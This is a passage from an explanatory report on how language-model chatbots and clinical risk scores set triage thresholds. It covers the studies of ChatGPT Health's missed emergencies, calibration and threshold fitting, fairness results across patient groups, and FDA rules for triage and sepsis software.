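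Newer chatbots still miss urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a blinded benchmarking study of respiratory questions, found under-triage in 4 of 50 high-risk responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 of 50 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 of 50 from Grok 4.1. It used different questions from the ChatGPT Health study, so its figures do not measure how much ChatGPT has improved.

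### Inferring a cost ratio from two questions

Yamin and colleagues, at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, reused the vignettes to separate two possible causes of a missed emergency. A chatbot may fail to recognize the danger, or it may recognize some danger but require too high a probability before recommending emergency care. They tested six models, each at three levels of reasoning (the amount of intermediate working a model does before answering).

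They first gave a model a description of one patient and asked for the probability, from 0 to 1, that the patient needed emergency care now. The prompt did not mention costs or what would follow from the answer. The result is called an elicited probability because the model writes it in response to a question. They also gave the model the same description in a separate conversation, so that it could not adjust one answer to match the other, and asked whether the patient should go to the emergency department, yes or no.

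The pairs of answers show roughly where the threshold lies. Suppose a model gives five patients probabilities of 0.02, 0.10, 0.25, 0.60 and 0.95, and recommends emergency care for the last three. Its threshold is between 0.10 and 0.25. By the formula that links thresholds to the relative harm of the two errors, this corresponds to treating a missed emergency as between three and nine times as bad as an unneeded visit.

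Real answers are less consistent, and a model's answer may be yes at 0.20 but no at 0.30. The researchers therefore fitted a logistic curve to the chance of a yes at each elicited probability and took the threshold from it. A single threshold generally reproduced 80 to 100% of a model's decisions.

Finally, they stated a cost ratio in the prompt and inferred the ratio again from the new decisions. In one prompt, for example, they set the cost of a missed emergency at 10 and the cost of an unneeded visit at 1, and asked for the decision with the lowest expected cost. They tested seven stated ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1.

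With reasoning on, the GPT and DeepSeek models followed these ratios closely over most of the range, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. With reasoning off, the decisions of GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly changed with the ratio. Claude models changed their decisions in the right direction but by less than the prompt called for, especially at the extremes. Stating the threshold instead of the ratio gave similar results. A developer who writes a cost ratio into a prompt therefore has to test whether the model's decisions follow it.

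When the prompt stated no ratio, the inferred ratios varied widely between models and reasoning levels. All favoured avoiding missed emergencies, some moderately and others strongly. So a developer who switches models or changes the reasoning level can change the trade-off without meaning to.

An inferred ratio also depends on the model's own probabilities, and Yamin and colleagues found that most of the models were poorly calibrated. The ratios therefore describe how each model's answers relate to one another and may differ from the actual trade-off for patients.

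### How much of the failure the threshold explains

Yamin and colleagues based their main comparison on the 64 emergency responses and 512 responses from less urgent cases. They excluded responses to cases for which physicians had accepted either C or D. The table compares ChatGPT Health's published answers with those of other models that received no stated cost ratio.

| | Emergencies caught | Other patients sent unnecessarily |
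|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | 48% | About 10% |
| Other models | 94–100% | 12–28% |

The elicited probabilities had AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.99, including those from GPT-5-mini, the model on which ChatGPT Health reportedly ran. The underlying model could therefore rank these emergencies above most of the other cases. Yamin and colleagues infer that much of the failure came from how the tool turned its assessment into a decision, not from a lack of medical knowledge. As evidence, they report that GPT-5-mini caught roughly 50% more of the emergencies when the prompt weighted missed emergencies five or ten times as heavily, without making more unneeded referrals.

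But a high threshold cannot be the whole explanation. The AUROC is the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. If that curve passes through 48% sensitivity at a 10% false-alarm rate, sensitivity is at most 48% over the first tenth of the curve's width and at most 100% over the rest. The area is therefore at most 0.1 × 0.48 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.948, and it reaches that only if sensitivity jumps from 48% straight to 100%.

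This maximum is just below the lowest AUROC in the study. Unless rounding accounts for the difference, no threshold applied to GPT-5-mini's probabilities could have produced ChatGPT Health's results. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gap remains, since the tool caught fewer emergencies than those probabilities would allow at the same rate of false alarms. They suggest the tool may not have applied one consistent trade-off.

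The gap was smaller in a larger analysis of 1,248 responses, where the AUROCs of the models with high reasoning ranged from 0.88 to 0.94. That analysis counted 640 responses as emergencies, but 448 of them concerned patients for whom physicians were unsure whether the emergency department was necessary. For most of these patients, the original study accepted a recommendation to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but this analysis counted it as a miss. Choosing between two acceptable answers depends on where the threshold is set, so a threshold would be expected to explain these results better, but this does not show that a threshold explains the dangerous errors.

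The tool told most patients with minor problems to see a doctor, which does not suggest a general preference for saving resources either. A four-level scale has three boundaries, each with its own threshold, as in TriageGO. ChatGPT Health may have had a low threshold for recommending any doctor's visit and a high one for recommending the emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues instead suggest that it tended towards the middle of the scale, perhaps because extreme cases were rare in its training data.

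Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this by repeating the experiment, because the version in the study is no longer publicly available and OpenAI has not disclosed its hidden instructions, safeguards or settings. GPT-5-mini's decisions resembled the tool's more than any other model's did, but GPT-5-mini leaned towards caution when tested by itself. The product's instructions could explain the difference, as could the answer options, since Yamin and colleagues asked a yes-or-no question while the original test also offered a visit within 24 to 48 hours.

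The evidence supports the narrower claim that GPT-5-mini had enough medical knowledge to rank these cases well, and that capable models make different decisions when told how bad each kind of error would be. In the main analysis, even the first part of this claim rests on few cases, because the 64 emergency responses come from the same two scenarios as the 52% figure.

### How the answer format changes the error rate

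The answer format may explain some of the remaining gap. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave six newer models the 60 original vignettes in several formats, without the variations in race, gender, remarks and obstacles. The results for the two versions of the asthma and ketoacidosis cases varied widely.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 17% |
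| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 50% |
| Patient's own style | One of four letters | 21% |

In the third row, every answer that counted as under-triage recommended same-day care. In the symptoms-only ketoacidosis case, for example, the models told the patient to check glucose and ketone levels immediately, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or couldn't be checked. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then assigned each answer a letter based on its main recommendation, and often chose C. The scale goes directly from "now" to "within 24 to 48 hours", so it has no letter for a recommendation to see a doctor within a few hours.

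This helps to explain the 50%, but not ChatGPT Health's 52%, because the original prompt made ChatGPT Health choose a letter itself, so nobody had to interpret its advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also could not separate a change in scoring from a change in advice, because the models wrote a new answer for each format. They claimed in an earlier version of the paper that format, not capability, caused the failures, but have since narrowed that claim.

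In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) studied three much smaller models whose internal activity researchers can examine. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell from this activity whether a case was an emergency. While a model was processing the patient's description, the probe's AUROC was 0.95 to 1.00. Just before the model chose a letter, the AUROC fell to 0.87 for one model, 0.84 for another and 0.53, close to chance, for the third.

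This suggests a third explanation besides missing knowledge and a high threshold. Information about urgency may be present when a model reads the case but have less influence when it picks a letter. However, a probe can detect information that the model never uses, and this one was trained on the correct answers to only 60 cases. When the researchers altered internal features linked to the format in one model, at most 2 of its 60 answers changed. Choosing a letter also lowered accuracy only in the smallest model and raised it in the other two. The study therefore offers a plausible explanation for ChatGPT Health's errors but does not confirm it.

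### When missing information is a reason not to decide

In free text, 60% of the newer models' answers made the advice depend on something the patient had yet to check or report. Decision theory often supports such conditional advice. Suppose 100 people with type 1 diabetes tell a chatbot that they feel thirsty and sick, and 20 of them have ketoacidosis. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as an unneeded visit, the threshold for sending someone to the emergency department is about 9%, so the chatbot should send all 100, even though 80 of them don't need to go.

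Suppose the chatbot first asks for glucose and ketone readings, which are high in 19 of the 20 people with ketoacidosis and 6 of the other 80. It sends only those 25 people. The total harm falls to 16, counting 6 for the unneeded visits and 10 for the missed case. Asking is worthwhile because the answer can change the decision and takes only a few minutes to get. A patient without a meter is still above the threshold and should go at once, as should anyone who is struggling to breathe.

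Current models often fail to ask for information. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* compared four general-purpose language models with Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that assigns a probability to each of several possible actions. At each of 135 points in 62 reconstructed cases, the models had to choose whether to ask for information or recommend self-care, non-urgent care or urgent care.

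At 37 of the points, the correct action was to ask for more information. Jev recognized 3 of them, and the other models recognized between 0 and 10. But Jev correctly identified 22 of the 26 points that called for urgent care. A model can do well on obvious emergencies and still give premature advice when an essential fact is missing. The researchers turned off or minimized reasoning to get fast answers, so the same models might do better with more time.

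Asking Jev separately whether it had enough information changed the result considerably. It then recognized 36 of the 37 gaps, but also asked for more information at 54 of the 98 points where it already had enough. The result fits the argument in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) that models have the knowledge to ask for missing facts but are not trained to ask. It also shows that telling a model to look for gaps can produce many needless questions, which could delay urgent care or make users stop answering.

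None of the five models was well calibrated in the four-action test. Their expected calibration errors, here the average gap between a model's confidence in its chosen action and its accuracy, ranged from 0.13 to 0.32, with Jev at 0.23. Jev's error was only 0.08 on 453 health conversations from another benchmark. One possible answer there was to recommend emergency care only under certain conditions, and Jev chose it in 154 of the 180 conversations where it was correct. This option may partly explain the lower error, because it let Jev give useful advice while a fact was still missing.

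### Fitting a threshold to reviewed cases

A hospital can use locally reviewed cases to choose a chatbot's threshold, as it can with other miscalibrated models. In this invented example, clinicians review 300 conversations and decide which patients needed emergency care. The chatbot gives only four different probabilities.

| Probability from the model | Patients | Emergencies | Actual frequency |
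|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 150 | 1 | 0.7% |
| 0.4 | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| 0.6 | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 30 | 24 | 80% |

The hospital considers a missed emergency ten times as bad as an unneeded visit. If it applied the matching threshold of 9% directly to the model's figures, it would send all 300 patients to the emergency department, 259 of them unnecessarily. It can instead try each cut-off on the reviewed cases and add up the errors, counting each missed emergency as ten unneeded visits. A cut-off of 0.4 results in 110 unneeded visits and one missed emergency, for a weighted total of 120. At 0.6 there are 34 unneeded visits and five missed emergencies, for a total of 84, and at 0.8 the total is 176.

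The best cut-off is 0.6 because the actual frequency of emergencies crosses 9% between the second group and the third. It will stay the best only while future patients with the same figures resemble those the clinicians reviewed.

A small sample can put the cut-off in the wrong place. If eight rather than four of the 80 patients at 0.4 had needed emergency care, the best cut-off would have been 0.4. Fitting the cut-off also cannot help if the model gives low risk estimates to one kind of emergency, such as an asthma attack in someone who can still speak in full sentences. To catch those patients, the hospital would have to send nearly everyone to emergency care.

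The match between figures and patients can also change from one group of cases to another. For Jev, the researchers used one group to choose thresholds that would flag as many information gaps as possible while raising false alarms at no more than 10% of the points with enough information. When they tested these thresholds on another group, false alarms occurred at 16 or 15 of the 98 points with enough information, depending on how they had asked about missing information. This was about one and a half times the limit. Chance could explain part of the excess in such a small test, and a threshold that just meets a limit on one set of cases will also tend to exceed it on the next.

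When the researchers rephrased the question about missing information but kept the threshold at 0.5, between 15 and 17 of the 135 decisions changed, depending on the question format. A hospital may therefore have to re-estimate a fitted threshold periodically, as Yamin and colleagues note. OpenAI continuously updates ChatGPT Health, and any update could make the old threshold wrong. An outside hospital may not know that it needs to review new cases.

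## Whether one threshold treats patient groups alike

A threshold that suits a hospital's patients on average can work very differently for young and old patients. In their study of Epic's second sepsis model, Tuttle and colleagues broke down the results by age, counting each stay once and using a threshold of 25 for everyone.

| Age | Stays | With sepsis | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | AUROC |
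|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 7,647 | 54 (0.7%) | 35.2% | 99.2% | 22.9% | 0.87 |
| 34 to 69 | 16,485 | 445 (2.7%) | 58.9% | 91.1% | 15.6% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 7,808 | 550 (7.0%) | 67.1% | 67.8% | 13.7% | 0.75 |

The model missed about two-thirds of the sepsis cases in the youngest group and one-third in the oldest. Among patients without sepsis, fewer than 1 in 100 of the youngest had a false alarm, compared with nearly 1 in 3 of the oldest. Patients over 69 accounted for a quarter of the stays but about 60% of the false alarms.

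It is unclear which age group fares worse. A flag brings an earlier evaluation, so young patients with sepsis lose most when the software misses them. But older patients may get more needless tests and antibiotics, and their group has more than six false alarms for each correct flag, compared with just over three among the youngest. If nurses learned from this to discount flags on older patients, they would be doing so in the group with more than half of the sepsis cases.

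### Unequal error rates from correct probabilities

Sepsis was ten times as common in the oldest group as in the youngest. A difference in prevalence can produce this kind of pattern even when a model's probabilities are right for everyone. Suppose each group has 1,000 patients and a model gives every patient a risk of either 20% or 2%. Both figures are correct in both groups, and the hospital flags patients whose predicted risk is 5% or more.

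| | Older | Younger |
|---|---|---|
| Given 20% and flagged | 500 | 50 |
| Of these, with the condition | 100 | 10 |
| Given 2% and not flagged | 500 | 950 |
| Of these, with the condition | 10 | 19 |
| Sensitivity | 91% | 34% |
| False alarms among those without the condition | 45% | 4% |
| PPV | 20% | 20% |

Patients with the same risk get the same treatment at any age. The error rates differ because most of the older patients with the condition have a predicted risk of 20%, while most of the younger ones are among the 950 at 2%, where the model cannot distinguish them from healthy people.

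Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why a hospital cannot remove this difference while keeping the PPV equal. The formula for PPV can be rearranged as

1 − *Sp* = *π*/(1 − *π*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × *Se*.

If two groups have the same PPV and sensitivity but different prevalence *π*, their false-alarm rates, on the left, must differ. In the example, the odds *π*/(1 − *π*) are 4.1 times as high in the older group, so with equal PPV and sensitivity, older patients without the condition would get false alarms 4.1 times as often as younger ones.

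The proof came out of a dispute about COMPAS, software that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The manufacturer replied that these ratings were right equally often for both groups. Both findings could be true because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white ones. A high-risk rating could bring a defendant a harsher penalty, but in triage it brings a patient faster care, so a missed case usually does the patient more harm than a false alarm.

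Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result that involves no threshold. They consider a model that is calibrated within each group, and ask whether people with the condition can also have the same average score in both groups, and likewise people without it. Let *y* be the average score of people with the condition and *x* that of people without it. Calibration means that a group's scores add up to its number of cases, so

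*π* = (1 − *π*)*x* + *πy*, or (1 − *π*)*x* = *π*(1 − *y*).

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, *π* must be the same too, unless the model is perfect, with *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. In the invented example, patients with the condition have an average score of 18% in the older group and 8% in the younger. A model can come close to meeting all the conditions only if it is nearly perfect or the groups have nearly equal prevalence.

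Neither proof rules out equal error rates at one particular threshold. Suppose 10% of one group and 2% of another have the condition. A model could give each patient in the first group a risk of either 47% or 2.4%, and each patient in the second either 14% or 0.45%. With the right number of patients at each risk, the model would be calibrated in both groups, and a 5% threshold would have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in both. But 47% of flagged patients in the first group would have the condition, compared with 14% in the second. Few real models will fit this pattern, and a hospital that forces error rates to match will usually have to treat patients with equal risks differently.

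### What prevalence does not explain at Tufts

At Tufts, the oldest patients without sepsis had false alarms roughly 40 times as often as the youngest. By Chouldechova's formula, the oldest group's higher odds of sepsis account for a factor of 10.7, its higher sensitivity for 1.9 and its lower PPV for another 1.9. One would expect higher sensitivity in a group at higher risk, as in the invented example. The lower PPV is more puzzling, since higher prevalence usually raises PPV.

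PPV can differ between younger and older patients even if the score means the same thing for both, because PPV reflects the average risk of everyone above the threshold. The few young patients who reach 25 may score far above it, while many older patients score just above it. Older patients probably also stay longer, which gives them more chances to reach 25.

The AUROC of 0.75 suggests a weakness that prevalence alone cannot explain. Other illnesses may be making sepsis harder to detect in older patients, as they seem to do in patients with cancer.

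To find out whether a score of 25 means the same risk at every age, the hospitals would have to compare how often younger and older patients who scored close to 25 went on to develop sepsis.

Differences by sex were small. Sepsis occurred in 3.9% of white patients' stays and 1.9% of Black patients' stays. Sensitivity was 63.1% for white patients and 59.7% for Black patients, a gap that could easily be due to chance with only 77 cases among Black patients. PPV was also similar, at 14.3% for white patients and 16.3% for Black patients.

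In these figures, a patient counted as having sepsis only if staff had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. If staff ordered them less readily for Black patients, some of their cases would be missing from the data, and the model's true sensitivity for that group could be lower than 59.7%.

### An error that a hospital can repair

Patient groups can have unequal error rates even when every predicted probability is right. If predictions are miscalibrated within a group, some of that group's probabilities are wrong, and a hospital can correct them.

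Suppose a model predicts a 4% risk for each of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 10 of the men and 70 of the women turn out to have the condition. The overall rate is 4%, so a calibration plot for the whole hospital looks perfect. But with a threshold of 5%, the software flags none of the women, although their real risk is 7%. Recalibrating separately by sex would change the predicted risk to 1% for the men and 7% for the women. At the same threshold, the software would then flag all the women, including the 70 with the condition.

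Kleinberg and colleagues point out that people who know a score means different risks in different groups have a reason to treat the groups differently. Calibrating the score within each group removes that reason. For example, a nurse who knew that a predicted risk of 4% meant an actual risk of 7% for women would be right to see women with that score sooner.

A hospital needs many cases in each group to check this. The three Tufts hospitals took 11 weeks to collect the 54 cases among their youngest patients. That might be enough to correct a large error in the model's constant term, but collecting the 200 cases needed for a precise calibration curve would take more than nine months, and much longer for a smaller group, such as young Black patients.

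### Bias in the records

Recalibration works only if the records accurately show who was ill, but records also include staff judgments, which can differ between groups. *Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients* (2025) examined a model that predicted which children in an emergency department would be admitted. The nurse's triage score influenced the prediction more for Black children than for white children, which the paper attributes to disparities in how nurses assigned the scores. These disparities were especially large among children with normal vital signs, where a nurse has less information to base a score on.

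If nurses need to see stronger signs of illness before rating a Black child as urgent than a white child, a less urgent rating is less reassuring for a Black child. A model that treats the rating the same way for every child would then underestimate some Black children's risk.

Leaving out the nurse's rating would not remove every source of bias. TriageGO uses the predicted probability of admission to separate levels 3, 4 and 5. If doctors admit one group less readily than others with the same illness, a model trained on those admissions could recommend less urgent levels for that group, and its predictions would still match the recorded admissions.

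Language models can also respond to the way staff describe a patient. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes an experiment by Jarrett and colleagues with emergency records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The researchers paired patients who had seemed similarly ill on arrival, where only one later deteriorated. They asked three open-source language models which patient should come first, then added a detail to the record and asked again. Initially, all three models did much better than chance at choosing the patient who later deteriorated.

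*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of added detail. Describing the sicker patient as a frequent visitor moved the model's choice to the other patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. Results varied considerably between models, but the frequent-visitor label did harm with every model and at both hospitals. Stigmatizing wording caused 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more harmful changes than neutral wording.

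Not all of that difference is due to tone, because the researchers compared descriptions of different clinical situations: "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" and "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". Injecting heroin that day increases the risk of overdose and serious infection, so it is a poor reason to lower a patient's priority. But the comparison cannot show how the models would respond to two descriptions of the same facts.

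The researchers also added the details themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether real frequent visitors deteriorate less often than other patients. If they do, a calibrated model would rank them lower on average and still miss some who are seriously ill. To distinguish this from unjustified bias, a hospital would need to check how often its own frequent visitors deteriorate at each predicted risk. Telling a language model to ignore the wording may not help much. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, found that stigmatizing notes moved models towards less aggressive care and that changing the prompt did not fully correct this.

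Race, language and insurance status had no consistent harmful effect in Jarrett's experiment, but other studies did find effects of demographic labels. One, described in UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, changing only details such as race, income or housing. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, described in SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026), teams of language models rated patients labelled Black as more urgent in 57 of 60 runs and showed no difference in the other three. Rating one group as more urgent can harm the patients who move down the queue as a result. The studies used different models and tasks, so a hospital cannot assume that its own model will behave like any of those tested.

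A correct base rate can also lead to a bad decision. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described the same symptoms of raised pressure in the head, including a persistent headache and blurred vision, to three chatbots and changed only the patient's age and gender. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the emergency department for 6.7% of young women and 96.7% of men of the same age. GPT-5.4-mini did so for 6.7% and 66.7%. The models tended to diagnose the women with a type of raised pressure that mostly affects women of childbearing age, but to treat a tumour as a possible cause in the men. The difference disappeared at age 65.

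Wong concludes that such tools should separate urgency from how common each diagnosis is. That goes too far, because ignoring how common a dangerous condition is would make its predicted probability wrong. The mistake is to base urgency on the most likely diagnosis instead of the probability of a dangerous one. If a young woman has a 10% chance of a dangerous cause and a man has a 30% chance, a threshold of 5% sends both to the emergency department. The test used only one set of symptoms, so it does not show how often this mistake occurs with other illnesses.

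### One threshold, several thresholds or separate recalibration

A single threshold does the least total harm if the predicted probabilities are right in every group, a missed case is equally bad in each, and staff can see everyone flagged. In the invented example, also flagging the younger patients with a predicted risk of 2% would find 19 more cases but add 931 false alarms, or 49 per case. The hospital set its threshold at 5% because it would accept up to 19 false alarms per case. It could instead equalize sensitivity between the groups by not flagging older patients with a predicted risk of 20%, but it would then miss about 62 more cases among older patients without finding any more among younger ones.

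The argument against a single threshold is that it leaves most of the younger cases unflagged. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) proposes checking instead how much each group gains when a hospital introduces a model. If 19 false alarms offset one found case, the flags in the example are worth about 79 found cases per 1,000 older patients and 8 per 1,000 younger ones. Both groups are better off than with no flags, but older patients gain far more.

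Different thresholds for different groups make sense if the harms differ between groups. A hospital could justify a 2% threshold for younger patients if it judged a missed case among them to be at least 49 times as bad as a false alarm. It would have to defend that ratio on medical grounds, such as how much harm a delay does at each age, rather than choose it only to make the error rates match.

They can also make sense when staff cannot see everyone above the ideal threshold. The hospital then has to raise the threshold for at least some patients, and it could raise it less for the group that benefits least. If the patients who lose their places have a 20% risk and those who gain them have a 10% risk, moving ten places would mean finding one case and missing two. The paper on subgroup net benefit suggests plotting the available combinations of total benefit and benefit to the worst-served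 group, so that the hospital can see how much of one it would give up for more of the other.

Developers can also try to build fairness into a model's training, for example by penalizing poor performance in the worst-served group. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarizes a study by Pfohl and colleagues that found this typically did not increase net benefit. They recommend training the model without such penalties and adjusting the thresholds afterwards.

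Setting different thresholds for different groups also has a drawback, because two patients with the same risk may get different care. Each patient also belongs to several groups, and their record may list the wrong race or none. Anti-discrimination duties can also limit how a hospital uses such information.

Recalibration by group corrects the probabilities and keeps one threshold, so patients at equal risk are treated alike. For a score such as Epic's, setting a separate cut-off for each age group can have the same effect. If a score of 25 among the young and 32 among the old both meant a 5% risk, those cut-offs would flag both groups at the same actual risk.

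If the model overestimates risk in older patients, recalibration would reduce false alarms in this group but also lower the flag's sensitivity. To rank older patients by risk more accurately, the hospital would need more informative inputs or a model fitted specifically to them.

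## What US and EU law require of triage flags

The law partly determines whether anyone may recalibrate a model or move its threshold. If a flag is a medical device, regulators control what its maker can sell and how the maker can change it later. In the United States, the requirements depend largely on whether the FDA regulates the software. In the European Union, most triage flags come under both medical-device law and the newer AI Act.

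### The US exemption for decision support

US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act exempted software that supports clinicians' decisions if it meets all of four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January, gives the agency's current interpretation of the exemption. This guidance is not binding, but it describes where FDA intends to enforce the law.

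Under the first criterion, the software cannot analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or monitoring device, or a "pattern", which FDA interprets as repeated measurements of such a signal. One set of vital signs taken at triage is generally not a pattern, but hourly heart rate and oxygen readings are. Under the second criterion, the software must work with the kind of medical information that clinicians discuss with each other or with patients, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.

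The third criterion is that the software makes recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgment. Software that offers a list of options meets it, but software that gives a single specific diagnosis or instruction does not. Under a 2026 change, FDA will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

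The fourth criterion requires that the professional be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on it. FDA says software for urgent decisions does not meet this criterion because the user is unlikely to have time to do this. It adds that urgency increases automation bias.

The 2022 guidance dealt with urgency under the third criterion. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, concludes that moving urgency to the fourth criterion leaves FDA's overall approach to urgent software unchanged. The move still matters for urgent flags, because makers could otherwise have argued that the leniency for single recommendations covered them too. Now a flag that supports an urgent decision fails the fourth criterion, and the leniency does not apply.

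FDA's leniency toward risk scores depends partly on the time horizon. It covers software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart attack or similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not if the software predicts an event in the next 24 hours. It also covers estimates of the risk of death within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant, but not predictions of death in hospital that use near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation.

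Covington notes that FDA has still not defined when a decision is time-critical, so scores between these examples are hard to classify. The Dutch RISKINDEX predicts death within 31 days, which suggests that the decision isn't urgent, but the Maastricht doctors saw the score two hours into an emergency visit. A company that wanted to sell it in the United States could argue that it qualifies for the exemption, and FDA could reasonably disagree.

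### A CT flag, a sepsis score and a triage level

A CT flag is the easiest to classify. It analyses a medical image, so it fails the first criterion however well it explains itself.

FDA counts a sepsis alert as a device even if it uses only routine entries in the patient's record. The guidance gives the example of software that analyses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition, "such as stroke or sepsis", and alerts a professional. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), repeated the example in a March presentation, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, and explained that such software fails the third and fourth criteria because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports time-critical decisions. Another example in the guidance, an alert for deterioration based on hourly readings, fails all four criteria.

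No example matches software that recommends a triage level, as TriageGO does. Its inputs, such as age, chief complaint and one set of vital signs, probably meet the first two criteria. But it recommends a single level to a nurse who has only a few minutes. The closest example, which FDA classes as a device, is a stroke algorithm that uses a radiologist's findings and admission information to indicate whether to transfer a patient to a major stroke centre. By the same reasoning, triage-level software is probably a device too.

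TriageGO's plain-language reasons help a nurse check a recommendation, but under FDA's interpretation, an explanation cannot make up for a lack of time to consider it. This applies to level 4 recommendations as much as to level 2 ones, since a nurse who wrongly accepts level 4 could send a critically ill patient to the fast track.

The exemption covers only software for professionals. FDA says that software giving such recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, but the agency chooses not to enforce the rules for some lower-risk products. Covington notes that the 2026 guidance contains no new policy on health chatbots or symptom checkers, so it is uncertain how FDA will regulate products like ChatGPT Health.

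In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess their risk, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the proposed framework considers how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A chatbot that tells someone at home not to go to the emergency department would rank high on both, because no clinician checks the advice.

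### What the maker of a CT flag must show

CT flags have had their own device category since February 2018, when FDA placed the first one in class II, the middle of its three risk classes. FDA (2020) named the category "radiological computer aided triage and notification" in the order that made it a permanent regulation. Most later products reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. FDA cleared CuraRad-ICH, a flag for brain bleeds, this way in April 2020.

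The category's definition, which the consulting firm Innolitics reproduces, allows the software to notify chosen clinicians that a scan needs attention. The software may not mark or highlight any place in the image or remove a scan from the reading queue. It runs alongside standard care, which remains the default for every scan.

Under FDA's product code, the device provides no information from the image analysis other than triage and notification. This seems to rule out showing a predicted probability. The restriction helps keep a triage tool from becoming a diagnostic one, but it also keeps hospitals from checking the calibration of these flags.

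The label must summarize how the maker tested the product. The regulation, reproduced in FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, requires this summary to describe the data, report the algorithm's accuracy with its statistical uncertainty, and give separate results for relevant factors such as lesion type, disease stage and imaging equipment. The summary must also report how effective the triage is, for example whether clinicians review prioritized images sooner.

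That example covers only the scans that move up. FDA scientists have shown that this reordering can lengthen the wait for patients whose bleeds the software misses or who have a different emergency. A maker could meet the requirement by showing good results for flagged scans, without measuring those delays.

After clearance, a maker generally needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which can include a new threshold or a retrained model. Since 2022, US law has also allowed a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks they carry. If FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

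A plan could let the maker raise a threshold as long as sensitivity stays above 90% on a fixed set of test scans. FDA's guidance on these plans also allows changes that differ between sites, so a plan could include recalibration at each hospital. But makers don't have to submit a plan, and a maker without one has a reason to leave a poorly set threshold unchanged.

### An authorized sepsis test and the alerts inside record systems

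In April 2024, FDA authorized Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore through the De Novo route, which is for devices with no equivalent on the market. It resembles a laboratory test more than an alert, because a clinician must first suspect sepsis and order a blood culture. The software then uses up to 22 inputs to produce a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of sepsis within 24 hours, and assigns the patient to one of four categories.

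According to Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, which reproduces FDA's decision summary, the categories have fixed boundaries at scores of 12.2, 30.6 and 87.2. The developers set the lowest boundary for high sensitivity, accepting that half of the patients without sepsis would score above it. Twelve of the inputs are required, including two blood tests (procalcitonin and C-reactive protein) that the hospitals supplying the data did not routinely do. If any of these inputs is still missing after three and a half hours, the software gives no result. The 71-year-old woman with a cough would therefore have no score while the triage nurse was assessing her.

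Prenosis tested the model on 746 patients at three hospitals that had not supplied its training data. The AUROC was 0.81 or 0.84, depending on how the researchers combined three physicians' opinions about who had sepsis. The developers used Platt scaling to calibrate the model's output, but the labelling includes a warning that a score of 20 does not mean a 20% chance of sepsis. The warning is sensible because a calibration fitted at a few hospitals may not hold at others.

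The authorization also set rules for future devices of the same type. FDA (2024) requires tests on representative patients, with separate results for study sites and demographic groups, and a label that describes where the device may perform poorly. The maker must monitor performance in real use and have a procedure for telling users how well the device currently works.

For risk scores, the maker must also test monotonicity, which broadly means that a higher score should go with a higher risk. This requirement is much weaker than calibration. The invented model that tripled every patient's odds would pass, even though it more than doubled the number of flags.

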